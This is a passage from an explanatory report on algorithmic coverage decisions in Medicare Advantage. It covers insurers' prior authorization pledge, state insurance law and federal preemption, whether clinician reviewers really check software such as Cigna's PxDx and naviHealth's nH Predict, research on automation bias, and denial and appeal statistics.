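The 11% cut in prior authorizations is the main measurable result. SmartBrief's *AHIP26* puts it at about 6.5 million requests, a figure that implies around 53 million remain. TechTarget's *Major payers say they cut prior authorizations by 11%* reported a larger cut, of more than 15%, in Medicare Advantage. But insurers count all reductions since January 2024, almost a year and a half before the pledge, so some of the cut would have happened anyway.

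Insurers promised that 80% of their prior authorization approvals will come in real time. Gaynor's *Health Plans Announce Voluntary Commitment on Prior Authorization* incorrectly describes this target as an 80% approval rate. An insurer that approves 900 of 1,000 requests would meet the target by approving 720 of them immediately, and it could take longer over the 100 it denies. The target also covers only requests that arrive electronically with complete records. In 2024 only 35% of medical plans had fully electronic prior authorization, according to RealClearHealth's *Prior Authorization* (2025).

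The insurers' slide has the heading "AI Limited to Approvals", but the commitment below it is only that a licensed and qualified clinician will review denials made on clinical grounds. An insurer could keep that promise while its software recommends the denials. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told members of Congress in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", but that claim covers only Cigna, which also says PxDx is not AI.

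For Ruth Alder, the pledge could mean a faster approval for the nursing home. It does not cover the decision to stop paying on day 18, because that is a review during treatment, not a prior authorization. Doctors remain skeptical that the commitments will change much, according to AJMC's *FAQ* (2026). The targets are voluntary, so an insurer that misses one breaks no law.

### Would state insurance rules survive?

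State rules on insurers' use of AI have a defense against federal preemption that most state AI laws lack. In 1944 the Supreme Court held that insurance is interstate commerce, which cast doubt on the states' power to regulate it. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which leaves insurance regulation largely to the states. Under the act, a federal statute does not override a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance unless the federal statute "specifically relates to the business of insurance". Lawyers call this *reverse preemption* because federal law normally prevails over conflicting state law.

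The McCarran-Ferguson Act undercuts two arguments in Trump's order. The first is that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. In *Prudential Insurance Co. v. Benjamin* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld a South Carolina tax on out-of-state insurers because Congress had consented to state regulation through McCarran-Ferguson. The second is that the FTC Act overrides state laws. Under McCarran-Ferguson, the FTC Act applies to insurance only where state law does not regulate it, a limit the Supreme Court enforced in *FTC v. National Casualty Co.* (1958). The FTC therefore has little power over insurers in the areas that states regulate, which also weakens the case for relying on general consumer law.

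The McCarran-Ferguson Act does not exempt state insurance laws from constitutional limits outside the Commerce Clause. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Ward* (1985), the Supreme Court relied on equal protection to strike down an Alabama tax that favored local insurers. An insurance law with an exception like the one in Colorado's first AI act could face the same claim that xAI made.

A state would also have to show that its AI clause regulates the "business of insurance". In *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an insurer's use of a committee of chiropractors to judge whether treatment was necessary, which seems much like utilization review, was not the business of insurance. But *Pireno* concerned insurers' exemption from antitrust law, and in *Department of the Treasury v. Fabe* (1993) the Court read the protection for state laws more broadly,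 to include laws aimed at the performance of insurance contracts. Deciding whether to pay a claim is part of performing the contract, so a clause on how insurers decide probably qualifies. A clause that places duties directly on an outside software vendor is less certain to qualify.

The table compares an AI clause with a cross-sector law, which regulates many industries and so probably gets little help from McCarran-Ferguson.

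| Federal challenge | AI clause in insurance law | Cross-sector AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on interstate commerce | Probably fails | Possible |
| Conflict with the FTC Act | Probably fails | Possible, if courts accept the FTC's theory |
| Equal protection or free speech | Possible | Possible |
| New federal AI statute that does not mention insurance | Clause probably survives | Displaced where the two overlap |
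| New federal AI statute that expressly covers insurance | Displaced where the two overlap | Displaced where the two overlap |

Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, Congress can override state insurance rules if it does so clearly. Federal agencies may also be able to put conditions on grants, which the act does not prevent, but they need authority from Congress. The act does not help states regulate self-funded or Medicare Advantage plans, where other federal statutes displace most state rules.

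### The patient advocates' objection

The National Health Law Program, which advocates for low-income patients, accepts that an executive order cannot preempt state law. In *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, it fears that the threat of a federal lawsuit will make states enforce their laws less or pass weaker ones that insurers can evade more easily. It also expects vendors to present Medicare's AI pilot as a federally accepted standard, which would make it harder for states to require more.

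The administration replies that patients would keep their protection. The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers, according to Fortune (2026), and the March framework leaves general consumer law in place. This answers only part of the objection, because general consumer law does not require insurers to test their forecasts or open them to inspection.

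The warning about weaker laws has not come true so far, at least in the number passed. At least six states enacted rules on insurers' use of AI in 2026, after Trump signed the order. Some Republican officials support such rules, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who wants regulators to be able to inspect insurers' algorithms. Pressure on the content of bills is harder to detect. Axios reported that the White House had contacted legislators in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked. Alabama narrowed its bill, but lobbying by insurers could explain that equally well. Nobody yet knows whether the order has discouraged enforcement, since no regulator appears to have penalized an insurer under these clauses before or after it.

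### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in its November analysis *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to the law firm Proskauer, the administration asked Congress to turn its framework into law by the end of 2026. That now looks very unlikely.

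Congress probably won't pass broad preemption with few federal duties in the next two years. A House Democratic commission on AI had rejected even the Great American AI Act, and one of the commission's leaders, Valerie Foushee, denounced all efforts to preempt the states. A deal is still possible because some Democrats, including Trahan and Senator Maria Cantwell, support a national standard, but it would have to include much stronger federal rules than the March framework did. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

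The elections did not change the executive branch. The order remains in force, and the task force can still sue. Horowitz (2026) reported on December 7, in *States are writing their own playbook*, that states are going ahead with their own rules on AI in health care while federal policy stays unsettled.

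## Whether a human reviewer changes the decision

Insurers promise that a clinician reviews every denial made on clinical grounds, and most laws on coverage algorithms require something similar. According to NAIRO, the trade association for independent review companies, Medicare's AI pilot also lets software flag a request but requires a clinician to confirm any denial.

A human reviewer protects a patient only if the reviewer can reach a different decision from the software's. To do that, the reviewer needs the patient's records, time to read them and freedom to disagree. Reporting on Cigna and naviHealth suggests that their reviewers often lacked at least one of these.

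### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna doctors signed more than 300,000 PxDx denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica obtained. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through about five words in 1.2 seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took 100 hours of doctors' time. Two minutes each would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. The doctor with 121,000 denials had about 40 working days, so she signed roughly 3,000 a day. Even working eight hours a day on nothing else, she had less than ten seconds per claim.

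Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In its public reply, Cigna says that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match and have no incentive to deny them, but it does not explain in either response what a doctor could review in 1.2 seconds. Cigna adds that PxDx denials are less than 1% of its claims and that most patients pay nothing extra as a result.

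A doctor who looks at the same two codes again adds nothing, because the medical judgment is already in the list of codes. That would be a stronger defense, but it makes the signature pointless. The codes also leave out anything found only in the medical record, such as the reason for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test.

Real review would also have changed which claims Cigna found worth denying. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna's estimates imply savings of about $135 per denial for the nerve test it added to PxDx. If a proper review cost $200, Cigna would have lost money on each denial and would probably have kept paying for the test. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the creation of PxDx, defends the system by arguing that reviewing each denial by hand is inefficient and that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded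 care.

### naviHealth: within 1% of the forecast

Ross and Herman obtained internal documents that set a target for naviHealth's case managers, who prepare each case for a physician's decision. In 2022, case managers had to keep their patients' total nursing home days within 3% of nH Predict's forecast. For 2023, the company narrowed the margin to less than 1%.

Suppose a case manager has ten patients like Ruth Alder, each with an 18-day forecast, for a total of 180 days. The 2022 target would allow about five extra days among them, and the 2023 target fewer than two. If Alder needed daily skilled care until day 22, her four extra days would fit within the 2022 target, but the case manager would miss the 2023 target unless other patients left before their forecast dates.

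Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing goals that included this target and for filing documents late. Two other former case managers also described heavy pressure to meet the target.

naviHealth replied that the target uses company-wide data, is one of several measures of performance, and does not apply to the care of an individual patient. UnitedHealth, its owner, said that medical directors make denials using Medicare's criteria, and called it false that the company rewards staff for using the tool to deny care.

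Even if the target never applied to an individual patient, it gave case managers a reason not to ask for more days for anyone. Their workload also made it hard to argue for an extension. One had 27 patients, and 40 in a particularly busy week. In a 40-hour week, that is about 90 minutes per patient with 27 patients and an hour with 40, including meetings, phone calls and gathering records. Reading a 300-page medical record at 300 words a page would take more than six hours.

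The physician could in principle correct for this, but in 2021 staff complained that a physician reviewer kept rejecting their recommendations for more care. A supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of such complaints and trains its physicians to read every document. In Frances Walter's case, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day forecast when concluding that she had recovered enough to leave.

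This evidence comes from internal documents and a small number of current and former employees, and it predates CMS's 2024 rules. It shows that case managers had reasons to follow the forecast, but not how often the physicians departed from it.

### Automation bias

Reviewers may defer to software's output even when nobody pressures them to. Researchers call this tendency *automation bias* and have mostly studied it among clinicians making diagnoses.

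*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points.

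The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment that found a larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

Two 2026 studies of pathologists are more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. This was no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of 5,264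 observations.

The software's error rate probably explains much of the difference. The lung model's displayed prediction was wrong in about 2% of observations, compared with 30% of mammograms in the main set and half the cases in the ChatGPT trial. A reviewer who always defers to software does little harm if the software is almost always right. nH Predict's error rate is not public, so these studies cannot show how much harm reviewers would do by deferring to it.

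Another difference is how easily a reviewer can check the output. People defer more when an answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review. A pathologist can check an output by looking at the tissue again, but a coverage reviewer cannot check on the day of admission whether a patient will recover in 18 days. By day 16, she can check whether the patient still needs skilled care.

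*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is the study closest to claims review. Its participants checked whether court cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court can enter against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes, and were more accurate overall than reviewers without it. This is good evidence for using AI to check documents against explicit requirements, but the reviewers had no target that rewarded them for agreeing with the AI.

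Warnings can reduce automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, calculated from three other language models. Their diagnostic scores were 7.6 points higher than those of the other half. An insurer could add similar warnings to a review tool, but would need an independent way to tell which recommendations are doubtful.

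Reviewers are also poor at detecting bias. In an experiment by the EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's policy research group, hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI system as often as one designed to be fair. A nurse who reviews one stay at a time would probably do no better at noticing that a forecast ends coverage too early for disabled patients.

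Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people often cannot do what the policies expect. He argued that these policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors escape responsibility. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to present evidence, open to public review, that its form of oversight works. A health insurer could meet a similar requirement by testing whether its reviewers catch an algorithm's wrong forecasts.

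### Four legal tests

The weakest legal test of the reviewer's role is whether software was the *sole basis* for a denial. Iowa adopted it in a law that took effect in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Insurers there must also give the patient's doctor a written statement of the reviewer's qualifications. Washington requires insurers to disclose the reviewer's credentials to the patient as well. These disclosures could reveal that a reviewer was unqualified, but not that a qualified reviewer never opened the file.

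The second test, which Arizona uses and Utah will use from January 2027, requires *independent medical judgment*. A doctor who adopts the software's answer without considering the case fails this test even if she signs the decision, though a patient would struggle to prove the failure.

The third test, whether software *materially influences* a decision, comes from Colorado's 2026 cross-sector act. It determines when the act's notice and explanation duties apply to non-exempt organizations, but it does not forbid any denial. Its advantage is that adding a human signature does not end those duties.

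The fourth test is *meaningful human review*, and how strict it is depends on how a law defines it. A Washington law on government use of facial recognition requires only that the reviewer be trained and have authority to change the decision. Cigna's medical directors might have met that standard. Colorado's act requires reviewers to consider the relevant evidence and not default to the software's output.

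The table applies the tests to two denials.

| Test | Doctor signs a batch without opening the files | Doctor reads the notes, is unsure and lets the forecast decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sole basis | Insurer can argue that the signature is enough | Allowed |
| Independent medical judgment | Fails | Unclear |
| Materially influences | Notice and explanation duties apply | Notice and explanation duties apply |
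| Meaningful review, Washington's facial recognition definition | May pass | Passes |
| Meaningful review, Colorado's 2026 definition | Fails | Probably fails if she defaults to the forecast |

### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which software produced a score and a person nominally made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

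The dispute was over whether the credit score fell under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refuse a loan when the score is insufficient. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract.

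The court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Under Article 22, such a decision is lawful only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest it. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data, as a forecast of a nursing stay would.

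A forecasting company could be in much the same position as SCHUFA. If a European health fund bought forecasts from an outside vendor and its doctors ended payment on the forecast date in nearly every case, the forecast itself would probably count as the decision, so the vendor could not avoid Article 22 by calling the forecast a guide. A target like naviHealth's would be strong evidence that the fund draws strongly on the forecast.

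The ruling does not apply to US coverage decisions. It also does not specify how often a reviewer must reject scores to no longer count as drawing strongly on them, so the outcome depends on evidence about what reviewers do.

### How to show that a review was real

The most useful evidence would be how often reviewers disagree with the software, but that rate means little unless we also know how many of the software's recommendations were wrong. Suppose software recommends ending payment for 1,000 patients and reviewers reject 10 of the recommendations. The reviewers may have done an excellent job if only 10 were wrong, but if 150 were wrong, they approved at least 140 bad denials.

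An insurer could tell these cases apart by planting files with known errors among the real ones, as researchers did in the ChatGPT trials. If reviewers caught only two of 20 planted errors, the insurer could not reasonably call them an effective check.

Time records are easier to collect and would have exposed Cigna's 1.2-second reviews immediately. They can prove that a review was too short, but they can't prove that a longer review was careful, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Insurers generally do not disclose how long reviewers spend on cases that end in denial, according to BenefitsPRO (2026), an industry publication.

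*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several changes to the review. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the software's, give written reasons whether they agree or disagree, and have a workload that leaves time to think. The software can also show a range instead of a single number. Alder's reviewer would then see that similar patients stayed between 9 and 32 days, and would have no reason to treat day 18 as the end of the stay.

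No state AI clause appears to require insurers to measure review times, report how often reviewers disagree with the algorithm, or plant errors to test reviewers. The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. But the physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice was wrong.

A ban on quotas is the safeguard that existing law comes closest to requiring. Federal rules forbid most employer and individual health plans to hire, pay, promote or dismiss reviewers based on how likely they are to support denials. Medicaid managed care contracts must prohibit paying reviewers in ways that encourage them to deny necessary care. Neither rule covers Medicare Advantage, where naviHealth set its target, and neither mentions length-of-stay targets, so a company could argue that it rewards accurate planning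 rather than denials. A clear ban on judging staff by how closely patients' stays match a forecast would close that gap, and regulators could enforce it by reading the company's performance goals.

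## What the denial and appeal data show

Rules that limit forecasts, require qualified reviewers and ban quotas are useful only if fewer patients are denied care they are entitled to. Public figures do not show that this happened after CMS's 2023 rule began to apply in January 2024. Medicare Advantage plans denied a larger share of prior authorization requests in 2024 than in 2023, and about the same share as in 2022. But the denial rate includes both correct and wrongful denials. Separating them requires reading the files, and most denials are never reviewed again.

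### Denials before the rule

HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined the files for denials that 15 large plans issued in 2019. Reviewers drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 refusals to pay providers, according to RISE's *OIG report on prior authorizations raises concerns about MA beneficiary access*. They found that 13% of the denied authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The American Hospital Association (2022) reported that 18% of the denied payment requests met both Medicare's rules and the plan's own billing rules.

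AHIP, the insurers' trade group, warned against drawing broad conclusions from such a limited sample, according to Advisory Board (2022). For a simple random sample of 250, the margin of error on 13% is about four points, so the true share was probably between 9% and 17%. But unlike appeal statistics, the inspector general's sample had the advantage of including denials that nobody had challenged.

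Medical Economics reported that the review also identified a cause, which was that plans had applied clinical criteria not found in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an x-ray before approving more advanced imaging. The 2023 rule's limits on internal criteria address this practice.

The other main source on the years before the rule is *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage enrollees. The report concerns *post-acute care*, meaning care in a nursing facility, rehabilitation hospital or long-term care hospital after a hospital stay.

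UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of post-acute requests in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. CVS's denial rate stayed fairly stable, but the company put 57.5% more post-acute requests through prior authorization while its enrollment grew by roughly 40%. At a constant denial rate, that means about 12% more denials per enrollee. Humana's denial rate for long-term care hospitals rose 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions on how to evaluate those requests.

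The documents also show that CVS calculated it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient facilities. In 2022 it shelved a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

These data do not show how many of the denials were wrong, or how many of them software caused. In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested an automated model for authorizations, and committee minutes recorded faster reviews and more denials. According to the minutes, the model found evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. The denial rate would have risen whether the model was correcting mistaken approvals or producing wrongful denials, and the subcommittee had no sample of patient files to check which it was. It also found no evidence of how much Humana used predictive tools to deny requests.

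### The yearly figures

Plans must report their prior authorization decisions and appeals to CMS each year. The *overturn rate* is the share of appealed denials that plans reversed in full or in part. The figures below come mainly from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Most of the 2022 figures come from an earlier KFF release that Public (2024) republished, and the 2023 overturn rate comes from an American Hospital Association summary (2025).

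| Year | Decisions | Full or partial denials | Requests per enrollee | Share of denials appealed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46 million | 3.4 million (7.4%) | 1.7 | 9.9% | 83.2% |
| 2023 | 49.8 million | 3.2 million (6.4%) | 1.8 | 11.7% | 81.7% |
| 2024 | 52.8 million | 4.1 million (7.7%) | 1.7 | 11.5% | 80.7% |

In 2023, patients and doctors appealed about 374,000 of the 3.2 million denials (11.7%). Plans reversed about 306,000 of those and upheld the rest.

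The 306,000 reversals are just under 10% of all denials. If every unappealed denial was correct, at most about 10% of denials were wrong. If every unappealed denial was wrong, the figure was about 98%. Applying the inspector general's 13% to 2023 would give about 416,000 wrongful denials, and its 9% to 17% range would give between 288,000 and 544,000. These estimates are only illustrative, since the 13% describes 2019 and a smaller group of plans.

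A reversal on appeal does not necessarily mean the original denial was wrong. The plan itself decides the first appeal, and it may reverse because the doctor has now sent a document missing from the first request. KFF suggests another reason in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). If a plan upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. A plan that expects few appeals may therefore find it easier to reverse its denials for the patients who do appeal.

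KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures, for 2025. Six large insurers with 69% of Medicare Advantage enrollment denied an average of 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier series because KFF weighted each insurer's rate by its enrollment instead of counting every request equally.

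The combined denial rate for a group of insurers depends on how they are averaged. In 2024, Elevance received 3.0 requests per enrollee and denied 4.2% of them, while UnitedHealth received 1.0 and denied 12.8%. For 1,000 enrollees at each company, that makes 126 denials out of 3,000 requests at Elevance and 128 out of 1,000 at UnitedHealth. The combined denial rate is 6.4% if each request counts equally and 8.5% if the companies are weighted by enrollment. Enrollees at the two companies had about the same number of denials on average, although UnitedHealth's denial rate was about three times as high.

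### What else changed in 2024

Denials rose by about 900,000 in the rule's first year. Growth in Medicare Advantage enrollment added about three million decisions. At the 2023 denial rate, those decisions would have led to about 190,000 more denials, so growth accounts for only about a fifth of the increase.

Shortening a prior authorization list can also raise an insurer's denial rate, even if the insurer denies no more requests than before. In 2023 and 2024, UnitedHealth cut the number of services that need authorization and began a "gold card" program, which exempts certain providers from the requirement. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and denies 64, then stops requiring authorization for services that accounted for 100 of the approved requests. It now denies 64 of 900 requests, so its denial rate rises from 6.4% to 7.1%.

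Denials per enrollee avoid both problems because enrollment growth and the removal of routine approvals do not change them. Based on KFF's rounded figures, plans issued about 12.6 denials per 100 enrollees in 2022, 11.5 in 2023 and 13.1 in 2024. The increase after 2023 was therefore real, but compared with 2022, the 2024 rate looks more like a return to the earlier level than a deterioration.

The effect of cost pressure on denials is harder to isolate. In the inspector general's 2026 reviews, for-profit plans denied 13% of requests for nursing facilities and nonprofit plans 8%, according to LeadingAge, a trade group for nonprofit providers of care for older people. The inspector general concluded that financial incentives "may be partially driving" higher denial rates at some plans, Healthcare Dive reported. Denial rates also rise with the price of care. In June 2024, Medicare Advantage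 plans denied 12% of requests for nursing facilities, 54% for rehabilitation hospitals and 65% for long-term care hospitals. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing facility stay in 2023, $24,000 for a rehabilitation hospital and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital. Insurers would answer that waste is greatest in expensive care. AHIP cites an older inspector general estimate that Medicare paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion for care that was unnecessary or unreasonable, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*.

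The rule may have reduced denials while cost pressure increased them. Researchers could normally estimate its effect by comparing plans that had to follow it with plans that did not, but it applied to every Medicare Advantage plan on the same day. Medicaid plans and Affordable Care Act insurers would make an imperfect comparison group, and they did not have to publish uniform federal figures for any year before 2025.

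### Nursing home admissions after the rule

The most detailed evidence from after the rule took effect comes from two HHS Office of Inspector General reviews of data from June 2024, which covered 19 companies with 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollment. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers nursing facilities. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term acute care and rehabilitation hospitals. The table combines their results with the appeal rates KFF reported from them. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

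| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Overturn rate | Reversed, per 100 denials | Never appealed, per 100 denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17 | 82 |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13 | 69 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13 | 64 |

Nursing facility denials were overturned on appeal far more often than the other two kinds, but this may not mean they were less reliable. Patients appealed a much smaller share of them, perhaps only the clearest cases. The share of all denials that were reversed was fairly similar across the three kinds, at between 13% and 17%. The inspector general acknowledged that its data could not show whether a given denial was inappropriate.

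The 95% reversal rate is still hard to reconcile with careful first reviews. UnitedHealth received 42% of the nursing facility appeals and reversed its denial in 99.7% of them, according to Healthcare Dive. The other companies must have reversed about 92%, so UnitedHealth alone does not explain the result. AHIP attributes many denials and reversals to paperwork that providers left out at first. If so, a phone call might have resolved many of these cases without an appeal. Appeals took six days on average, and patients generally waited in the hospital.

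naviHealth processed half of all the nursing facility requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for plans that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Plans later reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. The higher denial rate could reflect its software, its reviewers or a different mix of patients, and the review does not separate these.

Plans and their contractors also denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. LeadingAge reports that some plans told the inspector general such patients might be too impaired to "meaningfully participate" in daily therapy. Presuming this about nursing home residents in general resembles the improvement standard that the *Jimmo* settlement rejected, though it may be a sound judgment about a particular patient.

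One insurer's denial rates can be compared directly before and after the rule took effect. Humana denied 6.3% of nursing facility requests in 2022 and 13.5% in June 2024, according to a letter to the company in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. This compares a full year with a single month, and Humana may have changed which requests it reviews. Still, the rate roughly doubled, which is the opposite of what CMS intended.

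All these figures concern admissions. A decision like the one that stopped Ruth Alder's payment on day 18 comes later, and LeadingAge notes that the inspector general did not examine requests to continue a stay, which facilities submit two to four times per patient on average. In July 2026, the senators asked Humana, UnitedHealthcare and CVS how many termination notices each had sent, how often patients appealed and won, and how soon the insurer sent the winners another notice. Those answers would show much more about length-of-stay forecasts than any admission data can.

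### What CMS's audits found

CMS's *2024 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*, published in July 2025, describes the first checks of compliance with the 2023 rule. The 2024 audits covered 36 companies and, as planned, nearly 88% of Medicare Advantage enrollees. Auditors looked at six requirements, including whether plans followed Medicare's coverage policies, published their internal criteria and used qualified professionals for denials. CMS concluded that plans "generally adhered" to coverage criteria, but warned readers not to judge plans' performance from the first year's results.

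The six checks do not cover whether plans consider each patient's own circumstances, which is the most important requirement for forecasts. Elsewhere in the report, CMS gives examples of reviewers overlooking clinical information that showed a service should be approved, and of a system error that issued denials by mistake, but it does not say how common these problems were.

In 2025 a dispute over a government contract reduced the number of audits. CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* again describes decisions that did not consider all the available information. CMS advised plans to give reviewers complete records so that they would not deny necessary care based only on "abbreviated summaries of medical records". That advice also applies to summaries written by a language model.

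CMS imposed 14 penalties, totaling $1.54 million, for violations it identified in 2025. Fifteen of the 18 violations concerned patients' costs, out-of-pocket limits or payments to providers. Two concerned subsidies for people with low incomes, and one concerned rejected drug claims. None involved denying a nursing stay or other medical care as unnecessary. UnitedHealth's penalty was $48,869, roughly what traditional Medicare pays for three nursing facility stays.

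Clean audits would be more reassuring if CMS had better data for choosing which cases to review. In 2025 GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that CMS could not tell whether plans' internal criteria affected access to mental health and addiction care. CMS proposed comparing each audited plan's criteria for up to 20 services with traditional Medicare's. It has since gone ahead with collecting the criteria each year, but told plans that it had not finalized some of the proposed tools. It is also piloting the collection of denial data by type of service and expects to require that data from all plans in 2027. KFF expects the results to take several years.

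### The "90% error rate"

The most widely repeated number about coverage algorithms comes from the 2023 lawsuit over nH Predict. The complaint alleged that UnitedHealth used a model it knew "has a 90% error rate", as Medical Xpress (2023) reported. That rate refers to appeals, which patients won more than 90% of the time, either within the company or before a federal judge, according to Medical Economics. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, as AIS Health's *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care* (2023) noted.

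Suppose a plan issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 20 of them (0.2%), and 18 of those appeals succeed. The overturn rate is 90%, but that is almost no evidence about the other 9,980 denials. The share of all denials that were wrongful could be well under 1% or over 99%.

Patients who appeal are also not typical. They are more likely to have a strong case, a doctor willing to write a letter or a relative who can handle the paperwork. Others with equally strong cases may be too ill to appeal, so the bias could run in either direction, but it probably makes the overturn rate too high an estimate for all denials. The 2019 figures support this. Plans reversed more than 80% of appealed denials, while the inspector general's random sample found that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's rules.

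The error rate for denials can also differ from the error rate for forecasts. Suppose nH Predict makes 1,000 forecasts, the plan denies care to 100 of those patients, and 90 of the denials are wrong. The denials have a 90% error rate, but the other 900 forecasts may have been accurate. And if UnitedHealth is right that it does not use the tool for coverage decisions, the 90% rate measures the company's decisions, not the tool's accuracy.

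Still, a company that loses nine appeals out of ten has good reason to examine how it makes its first decisions, whatever software it uses. The 97% overturn rate for naviHealth's admission denials in 2024 suggests that the complaint's number was not an anomaly.

A random sample could show how often plans wrongly stop payment, which appeals cannot. An auditor could draw 400 cases from everyone whose payment a plan stopped, whether or not they appealed. Clinicians who had not seen the software's forecast would then judge from the records whether each patient still needed daily skilled care, and note separately when the plan had lacked a document. If they found 52 wrongful denials, the rate would be 13%, with a margin of about three points. Comparing the stays that ended on the forecast date with the rest would give some indication of whether the software was responsible. Measuring the software's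 accuracy would also require a sample of approvals.

A second sample like the 2019 one could show whether wrongful denials fell after the rule, but it would have to be larger. With 250 files in each sample, a drop from 13% to 9% could be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 5.5 points. The inspector general plans to review a sample of post-acute case files next, according to TechTarget. That review should reveal far more about nursing home denials than the overturn rates do, but its results will not be directly comparable with the 13%, which covered every kind of service.

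## What courts have done with algorithmic denials

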